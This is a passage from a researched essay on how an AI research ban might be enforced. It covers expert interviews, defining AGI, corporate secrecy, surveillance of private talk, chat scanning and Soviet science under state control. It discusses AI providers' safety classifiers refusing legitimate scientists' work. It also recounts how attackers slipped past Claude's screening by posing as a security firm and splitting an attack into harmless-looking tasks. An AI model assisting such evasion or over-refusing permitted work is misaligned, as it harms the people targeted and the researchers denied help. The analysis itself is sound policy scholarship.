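The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the world's declared nuclear sites with a few hundred inspectors. A body of that size could interview everybody in the first two groups and most of the third. Interviewing the last group would take something closer to a large police force, and almost everyone questioned would be a student or a programmer who had once taken an online course. In his later paper, Scher settles on tens of thousands of people as a reasonable total, which an international agency could manage.

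These counts are most useful for limiting steady progress with current methods, where experience at a leading company matters a great deal. They are a poor guide to who will have a new idea. For example, a list of the world's most important nuclear physicists in early 1933 would probably have left out Szilard.

They also assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. At that point a secret project would need computers but no experts, so there would be nobody to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Anyone can copy an AI system, and small ones run on home computers. Scher suggests preventing the problem by keeping new models bad at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of their training data. That wouldn't affect models already on people's hard drives.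 Scher also points out that people object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But monitoring everything a model receives and produces includes monitoring whatever its users type.

### Small groups with ordinary hardware

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they admit that a new approach to machine intelligence "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Scher cites research showing that, even within current methods, about half of the innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100 chips to develop. The draft would let a group own 16 without monitoring.

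Byrnes, who expects the decisive discovery to come from people experimenting with small models, calls regulating this work "a hell of an ask" in *Foom & Doom 1*. He can't imagine governments treating a paper about a toy model like a nuclear secret, and he recalls that American export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading. He also thinks regulators would miss the dangerous research, because researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as more controllable or robust, which makes it sound like a contribution to safety. He believes most of them are sincere and expects them to persuade officials easily.

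Scher's best reply is that a ban doesn't have to catch everybody. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, and investors avoid businesses that could land them in prison. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10 per cent the limit would take 25 years to reach a single chip, rather than two and a half. The true gain would be smaller, because the people who carried on would try the most promising ideas first, but it could still be large. A ban on publication would help too, because Byrnes himself describes researchers building on each other's papers and code on the path to superintelligence, and they could do much less of that in secret.

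A ban works much better against gradual progress than against a single discovery. Cutting the number of people searching by 90 per cent makes a discovery less likely in any given year, but one person who breaks the law may be enough to make it. If Byrnes is right that little work would remain after the first impressive result, a ban would have little left to slow down. A commenter on his essay disagrees, and expects the first working version of any new method to be inefficient and to need a large cluster, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would give chip inspectors a chance to detect the work in time. Treaty drafting cannot settle this dispute, because it is about how discoveries in AI unfold.

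### What counts as general?

A ban also has to define what it prohibits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI draft published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defined superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández objects to definitions of this kind because a court could apply them only after the catastrophe. She prefers measurable limits like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Without such limits, she warns, company lawyers will find the ambiguities and advise their clients how to stay just inside the law.

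MIRI's compute limits meet her standard, and the earlier draft dealt with much of the difficulty by presuming that anyone who trained above them without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The research rules are vaguer because they depend on whether a method would "significantly" increase general abilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, and neither word is defined by a number. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a scanner's software on a tenth of the usual images. The draft encourages medical research like this, but the same method might make a language model much cheaper to train.

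The compute-equivalent gain from a method can depend on the size of the model, which would make it hard to enforce a ban on any method that saves more than, say, 20 per cent of compute. The improvement in Davidson's invented example would look too minor to ban in a small run, and the authorities could measure its real value only by doing a training run ten times larger than their own agreement allows. Hernández's examples of what a law might prohibit, such as an AI's ability to copy itself or acquire resources, are easier to state, but they describe a finished system, so a researcher couldn't use them to work out which experiments to avoid.

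Scher and colleagues leave these decisions to the Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions and update the boundary. They compare it to the American agency that decides what is secret under the "born secret" doctrine. Officials can probably make these decisions case by case, as Breit's committee did in 1940. Researchers would still struggle to know in advance what was legal, and cautious ones would avoid anything close to the boundary.

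### Who watches the authorities?

A body that interviews scientists, tracks their jobs and decides what they may publish would be useful to any government that wanted to silence people. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan could help authoritarian rulers but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and that shared control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse.

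The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would be giving up freedom to prevent a harm they don't expect to face. Under the proposed safeguards, the United States and China could each veto the other's decisions, which protects each government from its rival but offers little to a researcher whom both want to stop. Scher takes this danger more seriously in a later paper, which lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks. He considers whistleblower programmes fairly safe because they intrude very little, but says some of the other measures would need extremely careful design.

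### What companies already keep secret

AI companies have begun to restrict their own publications for commercial reasons. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists there. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

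Companies still publish a good deal, but it tends to show how well their models perform rather than how they made them. For example, Pachocki published pretraining losses for OpenAI's models and Kaplan did the same for Anthropic's, but Anthropic withholds the details of the research behind Claude Mythos Preview. Developers of open models reveal more. Meta and DeepSeek had described their methods, so the study of innovations that Scher cites could cover Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher thinks that if the leading companies leaked nothing, outsiders would have to rely on open research, which is perhaps several months behind the companies' own.

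Delaying publication of AI research by a few months can give a company a useful lead, but that delay would matter little in a halt meant to last for decades. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a competitor kept six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much compute to match the company's results. The company also continues the research and uses what it finds, which a treaty would have to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, but commercial secrecy would leave an equivalent agency for AI with less to read.

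Staff also take what they know to their next employer. Fortune (2026) reports that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks technical workers. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. A company can search a departing engineer's laptop, but Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. An engineer can remember one and explain it to a new colleague in a short conversation.

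## How far would the watching reach into private communication?

A laboratory inspector would find nothing if an engineer explained an algorithmic secret to a colleague over lunch, or if two students worked out a dangerous idea by text message. To stop an idea at that stage, a government would have to listen to conversations, read messages or see what people ask their computers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most complete description of such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", which is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell.

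### The freedom tag

In Bostrom's sketch, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes that operate day and night. A "freedom officer" there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use the system.

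The sketch includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what they need. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this would make oppression easier for whoever came to power later.

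He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives no source for the $140, but the percentage is easy to check. The table uses output figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and populations of 7.8 billion for 2019 and 8.3 billion for 2026. The 2026 population comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

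| Year | Measure of GDP | World GDP | GDP per person | Cost as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $11,300 | 1.23% |
| 2019 | Purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | $18,000 | 0.78% |
| 2026 | Market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $15,200 | 0.92% |
| 2026 | Purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | $26,800 | 0.52% |

The claim holds whenever GDP per person is above $14,000. When Bostrom published it, GDP per person passed that level only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. It now does so at market rates too, though partly because of inflation. If the $140 had risen with American consumer prices since 2019, it would be about $180, or 1.2 per cent of GDP per person at market rates. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and computers, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while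 purchasing power parity is better for the officers' wages.

It is less clear that $140 a year would be enough. That is 38 cents a day for the device, its data connection, storage, analysis and staff. Even at one megabit per second, a single video stream produces about 4 terabytes a year, and the tag has several cameras. If the software flagged one minute of video per person per month for human review, reviewing it would take about a million full-time officers.

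### From acts to ideas

The tag would record private communication without any change to its design. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see people's screens and everything they typed. But he designed the system to intercept preparations for mass destruction. Its software looks for suspicious movements and objects, so it could not distinguish a conversation about a dangerous idea from one about football.

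To catch a dangerous idea, the software would have to interpret what people said and wrote in every language and technical field, and predict where it might lead. Reviewers already find that hard to predict from finished papers. Conversation is harder still, because people leave out steps, use private shorthand and are often wrong. False alarms would far outnumber real cases, as they would with papers.

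The officers would also create information hazards, because they would have to understand a dangerous idea to check it. By contrast, an officer who watches someone assemble a bomb learns little that would help to build another. Bostrom mentions a variant in which a hundred random citizens watch an anonymous clip and vote on whether it needs investigation. If the clip contained an idea like "easy nukes", a hundred people would learn it from each alert.

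It is also unclear what the officer should do next. Police can't confiscate an idea as they could a bomb's parts. Asking the wearer for an explanation would confirm that the idea was important, which the wearer might not have realised. The police could then only watch the wearer more closely or isolate them from other people. Bostrom suggests that a government might fit tags only to "individuals of heightened concern", but nobody would have included the two students in that group.

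### Questions typed to an AI

More than a billion people already use AI assistants, and they often describe half-formed ideas to them before telling anyone else. The companies' computers have to read these messages to answer them, so the end-to-end encryption that protects many private messages does not normally apply. This allows companies to screen what people write, and they already screen a great deal of it, though for a narrow set of dangers.

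OpenAI's July 2025 system card (a safety report) for ChatGPT agent describes a two-stage screen for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. In a test, a similar monitor for the company's o3 model, released that April, missed four of 309 conversations that testers had marked as unsafe. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" learn from examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A version it described in January 2026 also examines the model's internal activity as it answers, and refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

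Hacking is harder to screen because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers claimed to work for a security company and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic discovered the campaign from a pattern of activity, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and informed the authorities and the victims. A screen that judged one message at a time would have been easier to evade.

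The companies keep ordinary chats for very different periods, according to policies they published in 2025.

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Chats kept longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Where law or security requires it |
| Anthropic | 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training on them | Up to two years if flagged as a violation, and seven years for the classifier's scores |
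| Google | 18 months by default, which users can change | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them, even if the user deletes the original |

Google has people read a sample of chats to improve its service and enforce its rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers. They can close the account, and may refer the case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

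A case from Canada shows how hard it is to decide which private chats to report to the police. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account the previous June because of violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the chats did not show an imminent plan. After the killings, the company promised to refer more cases. As a result, police will probably visit more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. A scientific idea would be even harder to assess, because it may not come with any threat.

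Screening also blocks legitimate scientists. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes stopped ordinary work, although it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers. It invited customers in biology and computer security to ask for exemptions. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a refusal rate of even 0.05 per cent would have stopped 1.25 million of them daily. The average understates the burden on virologists, whose normal questions are much more like the forbidden ones than other people's are.

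Vetting researchers is the companies' main remedy. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 announced a less restricted version for approved users in biodefence and the life sciences. In February 2026 the company began a similar programme for computer security, in which individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. Vetting helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers. It also requires people to identify themselves before they get the most freedom to ask dangerous questions.

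These screens detect questions that resemble known routes to a weapon or a cyberattack, not unknown ideas. A better way to train AI would look like ordinary programming, and the company reading the chat would have a commercial interest in the method. A user who wants to avoid screening can also run a downloaded model at home, where the provider can't see the conversation.

### Scanning messages in Europe

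The European Union has argued since 2022 over whether to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, a proposal that critics call "chat control". Its temporary rules let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament refused to extend them in March 2026 and they expired in April, according to *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group. In July a motion to reject their renewal fell just short of the required majority, according to Euronews' *Is the EU's chat control the end of private messaging in Europe* (2026), and the rules now run until April 2028.

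The EU lets companies search messages for known images and videos of child abuse and analyse text for signs that somebody intends to abuse a child. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* notes that end-to-end encrypted chats and audio are exempt. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan messages.

Negotiators have not agreed on a permanent law. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions reported in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new images of child abuse, and for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Parliament wants to allow only searches for known material that are aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

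The three EU institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The German Bar Association warns that this change could permit scanning on a person's own device before a message is encrypted, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though they still have major disagreements.

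Almost everybody condemns child abuse, and a computer can recognise a known abuse image by matching its digital fingerprint. If democracies struggle to agree on scanning for such images, they would find it much harder to agree on scanning for ideas. Searching for grooming is technically the closest comparison, because the software has to interpret language. But groomers tend to repeat the same tactics, so there are many past conversations to train the software on. A new idea may appear in only one conversation, in words that nobody has used before.

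### Do watched people stop asking?

Bostrom himself expects that people who thought everything they did was recorded might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful reading, speech or research because they think they are being watched. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect.

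Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, published a study in 2016 of the traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". He took the subjects from a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His data covered 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted a line to the monthly views that could change at the revelations:

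*V* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *t*₀)*D*

Here *V* is the number of views in month *t*, *t*₀ is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *c* measures a sudden jump or fall, and *d* measures a change in the trend. After Penney removed the article on Hamas, whose traffic followed events in Gaza, he found an immediate fall in views of almost 30 per cent. Views had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

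Alex Marthews and the MIT economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government, and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble fell by about two points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Outside the United States, searches for embarrassing terms also fell.

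The two studies used different data and agree on the direction, so a chilling effect probably occurred. Its size is less certain. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism depends heavily on the news, and Penney's counts left out mobile phones, which readers were increasingly using. Google's index shows relative interest rather than the number of searches. Both studies measured reactions to a sudden revelation, so they can't show how people would behave after twenty years of surveillance, when they might have grown used to it or become more cautious.

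Neither study measured private conversation or scientific work. PEN America, a writers' organisation, came closer in a 2013 survey of about 520 American writers. Twenty-four per cent said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject. The writers were reporting their own behaviour, and those most worried about surveillance may have been the most likely to answer.

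AI chats could allow better measurement of whether monitoring stops people from asking sensitive questions. OpenAI's August 2025 statement about police referrals was a sudden disclosure, like Snowden's, and a company can compare sensitive with ordinary questions before and after such an event. OpenAI's economists have already classified more than a million conversations by subject without anyone reading them. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation, however, and they couldn't distinguish people who stopped asking from those who moved their questions to another service or a model on their own computer.

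People use private conversation to recognise dangers, and surveillance could discourage that as well as the dangerous inquiry its supporters want to discourage. Kevin Esvelt might not have raised his fears about mirror bacteria with David Relman over dinner if they had both been wearing freedom tags.

### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen gives the best reply to these objections. He shares the usual horror of the Stasi and the KGB, but asks whether somebody could design surveillance that made people freer, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, many kinds of privacy, and the freedom to develop most science and technology. "Provably" means that the guarantees would be very strong, with mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

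Nielsen is encouraged by how little the designers of surveillance systems have tried. Most such systems have served the regime that built them, with weak outside oversight and no competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, yet such companies have done less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. That is modest comfort, because Apple can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave. He leaves open how to build the system.

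Cryptographers have developed some ways to search private data without exposing all of it. In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum described a way for police to find a phone that had been near several crime scenes. Investigators ordinarily collect the number of every phone near each scene, which can include those of many thousands of innocent people, and look for one that recurs. In their method, several independent agencies encrypt the lists in turn, so that identical numbers still match but nobody can read them. The agencies then jointly decrypt only the numbers that appear on every list.

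Apple designed a similar scheme for photographs in 2021. A phone would compare pictures being uploaded to Apple's storage service with fingerprints of known abuse images, and the company could view the matches only once there were about 30. To stop any one government from adding political images, Apple would accept only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. Researchers soon produced harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched, and critics warned that governments would demand other uses. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

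These methods protect privacy because the police or the company specify in advance what counts as a match. A list of known dangerous ideas would have to stay secret, so the public could not check that it contained only dangers and no political opinions. The system could require several rival governments to approve every entry, as with Apple's fingerprints, but then each would learn the idea. Nielsen's example of a service that puts its users first is the messaging app Signal, which protects them by being unable to read their messages, so it can't search those messages for dangers either.

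An unknown idea cannot be put on the list, but software can look for unexpected patterns instead. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, does this. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar summaries so that analysts see only the subjects of whole groups. This can reveal uses of AI that nobody thought to look for. However, Clio discards groups below a minimum size to protect individuals. A new idea that one person described in one conversation would be in a group of its own, so analysts would have to lower the minimum to one to find it, which would remove the protection.

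## What did state control of inquiry do to Soviet science?

No government has built anything like the freedom tag, but for about sixty years the Soviet Union supervised what its scientists studied, read, published and wrote to colleagues abroad. It also funded one of the world's largest research establishments, so its record is the best available evidence of how science fares under close supervision. The evidence is hard to interpret because Soviet scientists also lived through terror, a world war, central planning and chronic equipment shortages.

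### The machinery

Through most of the 1920s the Bolsheviks let scientists do their research if they were willing to put it at the government's service. That changed around 1930, according to the historian Holloway's *Science, Technology, and Modernity* (2017). The Communist Party took control of the Academy of Sciences, which ran the leading institutes, and stopped almost all foreign travel. Planners began to set research topics over the objections of many scientists, and Party philosophers searched scientific work for ideological errors. Important posts, such as institute director, required the Party's approval.

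Anything meant for print had to pass Glavlit, the state censorship office. Golovskoy (1985) quotes an émigré journal's complaint that even Glavlit's structure was a state secret. Libraries kept forbidden and foreign books in closed collections called *spetskhran*, which only readers with permission could use. *Spetskhran as a Distinct Feature of the Soviet System* (Bolshakova, 2025) describes how these collections took their final form by the end of the 1930s and gradually opened to more readers after Stalin's death.

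Institutes that handled secrets had a "First Department", a security office that held the classified papers and helped decide who could travel. It usually controlled the copying machine too, since a copier could reproduce banned literature. Private citizens could not legally own a copier until the last years of the Soviet Union (Garfield, 1990, *The Russians Are Coming!*). Censors also opened foreign mail, as the biologist Zhores Medvedev showed in the 1960s by tracking his own letters. Many secret institutes had only a post-office box as an address, and a plutonium-producing town of about 100,000 people in the Urals was known only as "Chelyabinsk-40".

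Some scientists kept working after their arrest. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes technical prisons where detained scientists had to develop weapons. Andrei Tupolev designed a bomber in one of them, and Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked for him there as a fellow prisoner.

The rules were strictest after the war. *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period* (Bukharin and Karpyuk, 2020) traces them to a government resolution of 8 June 1947, which made research in every field a state secret until the author had finished it and received permission to publish. The resolution covered classical philology and Buddhist studies as well as nuclear physics. In July the Politburo closed the foreign-language editions of three Soviet journals because they might inform foreign spies. The following winter, a secret order allowed libraries to give foreign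 literature, however old, only to scholars on an approved list. Had a similar order been in force in 1942, Flerov might not have noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared. By early 1949, nine of the thirteen articles in one issue of the *Journal of Ancient History* cited no foreign author.

The physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy, wrote to Stalin in 1948 to object. About 20 papers on cosmic rays were ready but could not be published until somebody decided whether they were secret. Vavilov argued that laboratories in several countries were making the same discoveries within a few months of one another, so delay would only lose the Soviet Union the credit. Secrecy also kept other Soviet scientists from using new results and from catching mistakes, which even experienced people made in such difficult work. In a second letter he proposed that a committee of experts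 clear papers for publication, much as Gregory Breit's committee had done in America.

Stalin does not seem to have answered, but the Academy slowly won back some discretion. In August 1951 its editors discussed whether each author should sign a statement taking full responsibility for keeping state secrets. One warned that this would only intimidate people, and another warned that authors would submit brief reports instead of articles and books. The Academy's instruction that October asked authors to confirm in writing that they knew the 1947 resolution, but made the editors responsible for the content. In the humanities and social sciences, each institute's scientific council could now decide whether a work needed checking for secrets.

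### Genetics

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, visited about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding, and prominent American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the government destroyed the field.

Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, promoted "vernalization", chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. Botanists had known of the effect since the nineteenth century but had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko wrongly believed that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. In 1929 specialists called the method promising and advised thorough testing, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it anyway. Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms at the time,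 and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the four or five that geneticists offered.

Holloway adds a practical reason for Lysenko's success. The geneticists' hybrid varieties required deliveries of fresh seed to the farms every year, which was hopeless in the chaos of the countryside. Lysenko's methods required no such deliveries and implied no criticism of collective farming. He blamed enemies when vernalization turned out to be laborious and sometimes harmful to the seed.

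Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the national agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president. In 1939 he and an ally denounced Nikolai Vavilov to the prime minister. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. At his plant institute alone, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, twelve more survived prison or exile, and over 26 lost their jobs. For comparison, Borinskaya and colleagues cite a count that the Nazis murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 in all of Germany.

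Biologists nevertheless kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when he organised a session of the agricultural academy on Stalin's instructions. Stalin edited the report Lysenko gave there. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Party's Central Committee had already approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. Only Joseph Rapoport never did. That autumn, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank, and officials had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed.

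Some breeders survived by lying. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the session that his work rested on Lysenko's principles. The people who knew best which methods worked were now giving the government false reports about them.

Recovery took much longer than the purge. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, among them the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the Party to end Lysenko's dominance. Physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories the next year. The first new genetics textbook appeared in 1963, and genetics returned fully to schools and universities only after Lysenko's protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power in October 1964. Between 1948 and 1964, biologists elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out much of the genetic code. The official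 who chaired the 1948 session went on to run the agricultural academy until 1978.

### Physics and mathematics

The terror reached physicists too. The police arrested or otherwise persecuted eleven employees of the physics institute in Kharkov, according to *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World"* (2015). Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, spent a year in jail. *Tachyons Before Tachyons* (2025) tells the story of Lev Strum, a theorist in Kyiv who had written about speeds faster than light. The police tortured him into confessing to conspiracy and shot him along with 36 other Ukrainian scientists and intellectuals. The authorities then destroyed what they could of his work.

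But the government never outlawed the content of modern physics. Within months of Lysenko's victory, officials began preparing a conference on how to teach the subject, with a draft resolution against "groveling before the West". They cancelled it days before it was due to open. Borinskaya and colleagues say that only the military value of nuclear research prevented an attack on quantum physics and relativity. Holloway finds it plausible that physicists warned Lavrentii Beria, the head of the bomb project, but notes that no document confirms it. There is firmer evidence that leading nuclear scientists complained to Beria in 1952 about an article attacking quantum mechanics. *A new answer to the Needham Question* (2011) adds that physicists had the most intellectual freedom inside the closed centre where they designed the weapons.

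Fields of physics with no military use had less protection. Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologue, accused Western cosmologists of promoting religion in disguise, as *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) recounts. Soviet science as a whole still made remarkable advances in those years, which the historian Alexei Kojevnikov calls its "main paradox".

Mathematicians fared best. In 1947 one of the Academy's mathematics journals printed a 66-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis by the Hungarian Paul Turán. An editorial in 1950 declared that Soviet mathematicians were fighting "servility" to foreign science, but the articles that followed it still cited foreigners. Bukharin and Karpyuk find that foreign citations stopped only in mid-1952, and they resumed soon after Stalin's death. Marxist doctrine had little bearing on theorems, and mathematicians needed no imported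 equipment.

Economics nearly disappeared as an academic subject. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) places the heyday of early Soviet economics at Nikolai Kondratiev's institute, which the government shut in 1928. After World War II, people such as Leonid Kantorovich helped revive economic theory, partly under the protection of mathematics.

The Academy's publishing figures for 1950 show the same ranking, except for biology. Physics and mathematics reached 164 per cent of their planned output, while economics and law reached 32 per cent. Biology reached 112 per cent two years after the ban on genetics, which shows that a field can publish a lot while its central theory is false.

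### How much the system produced

In 1991 the Soviet Union had 1.52 million people officially classed as researchers, according to Daily Sabah's *The rise and crisis of the Soviet science era* (2017). Soviet officials liked to say that every fourth scientist in the world was Soviet, but the country's share of scientific results was far smaller.

| Measure | Soviet share of the world total |
|---|---|
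| Scientists, by the Soviet claim | About 25% |
| Scientific papers at the end of the Soviet era | 4.6% |
| Papers from 1973–88 that anyone had cited | 4.0% |
| Nobel awards in physics and chemistry, 1950–91 | About 5% |

The share of papers comes from a study reported by HSE, a Moscow university. The third row follows from Garfield's count of 180,000 Soviet papers among 4.5 million. In *Scientists, the Public and the Party Under Gorbachev*, Josephson counts eight Soviet Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, out of roughly 155 awards in those decades.

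Taken at face value, these figures mean that a Soviet scientist published about a seventh as much as one elsewhere. But the official count of Soviet scientists included many university teachers who did little research. If the Soviet Union's true share of the world's researchers was half the official figure, the ratio rises to about a third. Indexes of papers and citations also favour journals in English. The Scientist's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?* found that only 17 per cent of Soviet articles in 1987 appeared in foreign journals. Many good papers therefore had few foreign readers.

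Garfield's list of the 100 most-cited Soviet scientists has 35 physicists, 32 life scientists and 30 chemists. Biology had evidently revived by the 1970s, although 32 is a modest number given that biology papers everywhere collect far more citations than physics papers. Only 35 of the 100 belonged to the Academy of Sciences, and none of the top four did. Garfield cautions against blaming political favouritism, because in his earlier study of the world's most-cited authors, 240 of 736 Americans, or 33 per cent, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences.

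### What happened when the barriers fell

The end of Soviet rule gave economists several ways to measure the effects of isolation. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used the fact that Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different branches during the Cold War. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary (2012). Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not, before and after the Soviet mathematicians arrived.

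The Americans whose work was closest to the émigrés' ideas published less after the émigrés arrived, produced fewer outstanding papers and were more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. If isolation had been holding back many powerful ideas, these Americans should have gained the most. The émigrés' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they had greatly enlarged the total. However, competition for a limited number of jobs in American departments could have hidden the benefit of new ideas. Ina Ganguli's *Immigration and Ideas* (2015) found a different benefit. After Russian scientists moved to the United States, Americans cited their old Soviet papers more often than comparable papers by people who had not moved. The papers were already in print, so publication alone had not been enough to spread the ideas.

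*Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) studied the flow of foreign ideas into communist countries by comparing 800,000 translations from before and after communism collapsed, using other countries as a control for worldwide trends. Translations from Western languages into those of communist countries rose fourfold and quickly reached Western levels, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two thirds. The quick rise suggests that readers had wanted these books for years. But publishers also became free to sell whatever made a profit, so the end of censorship can't explain the whole increase. The recovery was stronger in the applied and social sciences than in other fields, and more complete in Eastern Europe and the Baltic states than in the rest of the Soviet Union.

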